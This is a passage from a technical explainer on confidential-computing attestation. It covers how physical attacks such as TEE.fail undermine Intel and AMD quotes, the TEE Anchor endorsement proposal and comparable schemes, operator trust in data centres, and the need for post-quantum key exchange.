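New firmware also makes stolen signing keys for the old version useless if clients require the new version. But after a physical attack like TEE.fail, the thief can update his own machine and extract the new key too. Server processors use weaker memory encryption than the earlier SGX for personal computers, partly because Intel wanted to protect up to 1 terabyte of memory instead of 512 megabytes. Chuang and colleagues report Intel's view that a microcode update can't change the memory encryption engine, so a lasting repair probably requires new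 hardware.

Once someone discovers which machine's key has leaked, the hardware maker can revoke that machine's certificate, and clients that check the revocation list will then refuse its quotes. But a forged quote has a valid signature and a valid certificate chain, so if the attacker uses the key sparingly, there may be nothing to distinguish forged quotes from genuine ones.

Short-lived channel keys limit the damage from a single leak. But an attacker who can keep reading memory can copy every new key, and an attacker who has the attestation key doesn't need the server's key.

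Past sessions are often safer than future ones. If the server used a fresh key share and erased the session's secrets when the connection ended, an attacker who breaks into the TEE the next day can't decrypt a recording of that session. He could still read the contract if the program had kept a copy. With HPKE, the attacker can decrypt every recorded request encrypted to a key that the TEE hasn't yet erased.

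### Which machine signed the quote?

None of these defences stops an operator from repeatedly attacking hardware on his own premises. A client can reduce this risk by accepting only machines in places where it considers such an attack unlikely. Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain projects adopted location checks after the disclosure of TEE.fail.

*TEE Anchor*, the September 2026 proposal, adds an organisation's endorsement to the maker's:

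1. An administrator reads the processor's unique identifier from a quote or certificate and checks that the maker has vouched for it.
2. The organisation signs a certificate that contains this identifier, and publishes it.
3. The client checks the server's quote as usual.
4. It checks the organisation's certificate, including any revocation, and compares the two identifiers.

The additional check took about 5 milliseconds on TDX, 36% of the time that ordinary quote verification takes. It requires no change to the processor or its firmware. The organisation signs the processor's identifier instead of its attestation key because the key changes with security updates. If the organisation sells a machine or suspects an attack, it can withdraw the endorsement without waiting for Intel or AMD.

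This also limits what an attacker can do with a stolen attestation key. Intel's certificate for the key contains the processor's identifier, which the attacker cannot change. If he extracted the key from his own server, he can forge the measurement and the report data, but the certificate still identifies that server. AMD's certificate for the key also identifies the chip. AMD's report contains the identifier too, but an attacker with the signing key could set that field to any value, so the client should compare the endorsement with the certificate instead of the report.

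An attacker might have extracted the key before the organisation bought the machine. The endorsement would then cover a processor whose key the attacker already has. *TEE Anchor* leaves this risk to the organisation's purchasing process and suggests resetting the platform's keys when the machine arrives, if the hardware allows it.

#### How far does the endorsement prevent relays?

The endorsement prevents an attacker from diverting a client to a machine outside the organisation, because that machine's identifier isn't on the list. It also prevents a relay that uses a TLS key and a quote from an outside machine. An attacker must now get both the key and the quote from a machine the organisation has endorsed.

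But the endorsement doesn't tie the quote to the client's connection. A proxy can still relay a quote from an endorsed machine if the quote contains only a nonce, and so can an attacker who gets an endorsed server's TLS key through a bug. *TEE Anchor* assumes that neither happens. A client therefore still needs a quote for its own session, and can use the endorsement too.

The endorsement also doesn't protect against Staleus or Fabricked on one of the organisation's own machines, because an intruder who controls the hypervisor there can carry out either attack without entering the building.

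#### How would a client know which machines to accept?

The server can send the organisation's certificate with its quote, and the client can verify that certificate with the organisation's root certificate, so the client doesn't need to store a list of every processor. *TEE Anchor* doesn't specify how organisations should distribute their certificates. The lawyer's client software could include the root certificates of a few cloud companies, much as browsers include those of certificate authorities. Somebody would still have to decide which companies to include, and the client would need current revocation lists.

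A signature from the organisation shows that it claimed the machine as its own. It doesn't show an outsider that the machine is in a guarded data centre. *TEE Anchor* compares several other ways of identifying machines or their owners:

| Scheme | Who vouches for the machine | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| AMD VLEK | AMD certifies a signing key for a registered cloud company | SEV-SNP only, and intended for cloud companies |
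| Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements | The owner signs the machine's identifier | SGX and TDX only |
| TEE Anchor | Any organisation signs the processor's identifier | Clients rely on the organisation's own claim |
| Data Center Execution Assurance | The cloud company certifies a TPM linked to the TEE | Depends on a TPM, whose quotes take about 300 to 550 milliseconds |
| Proof of Cloud | Several organisations maintain a signed registry of machines and locations | Requires costly checks and a majority vote |

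Proof of Cloud comes closest to independent evidence of location, because its members can inspect a machine in person before registering it. But an inspection only shows where the machine was that day. Members may also use tamper-evident radio tags, but clients still depend on the registry to remove a machine that somebody has moved or opened.

### Who guards the building?

Intel advises anyone who relies on a platform to understand its physical protection, and suggests that owners identify the machines they control. This is sound advice, but if brief access to a motherboard is enough to defeat the hardware's protection, the client must still trust whoever controls that access. In many services, this is the company that the client wanted to avoid trusting.

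Chuang and colleagues object to the makers' threat model because many applications use TEEs specifically so that users needn't trust the operator, yet the hardware relies on that operator for physical security. Some blockchain networks let anyone join with a machine at any location if its attestation passes. The researchers demonstrated the problem on BuilderNet, which assembles blocks of Ethereum transactions and handles millions of dollars a month. A malicious operator could extract BuilderNet's configuration secrets and trade ahead of users without detection.

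Both sides are right about different services. If a small AI company rents confidential VMs from a large cloud company, its staff can't install an interposer. Attestation protects the lawyer's contract from the AI company, but she still relies on the cloud company to guard the hardware. An endorsement signed by the cloud company helps her confirm this arrangement. If the AI company owns the servers and endorses them itself, she gains much less, because it could authorise a technician to open the machine.

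Even then, the hardware makes some attacks harder. An administrator who works remotely, or an intruder with his password, can't read protected memory on a correctly updated machine unless he can exploit an unpatched flaw. To carry out a physical attack, he needs somebody in the data centre, and the company may notice. This protects the lawyer against a rogue employee or an intruder more than against a decision by the company's management.

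### Quantum computers

A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break both the signatures on today's quotes and the Diffie-Hellman exchange that protects the lawyer's contract. An attacker who wants to deceive her client with a forged quote needs that computer before the client checks the quote. But he can record the encrypted connection today and read her contract years later, once he can calculate the secret from the public key shares. *Towards Quantum-Resistant Trusted Computing* (D'Onghia and Lioy, 2026) calls this "Store now, decrypt later". Erasing the server's private values doesn't prevent this, because the recording contains everything the attacker needs. A service whose prompts must stay secret for decades therefore needs a quantum-resistant key exchange now, for instance with ML-KEM, for both TLS and the application-layer encryption.

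Switching quotes to post-quantum signatures can wait longer if clients check the signatures immediately. The switch is more urgent for receipts that an auditor may examine many years later, and for the keys that authenticate firmware on machines with a long working life. D'Onghia and Lioy recommend hash-based signatures for firmware. They favour FN-DSA for attestation, although its standard had not yet appeared when they wrote. FN-DSA signatures take 666 to 1,280 bytes, compared with 64 for P-256, so quotes and certificates would grow. The report data could stay as it is, because it needs to hold only a hash of the key.
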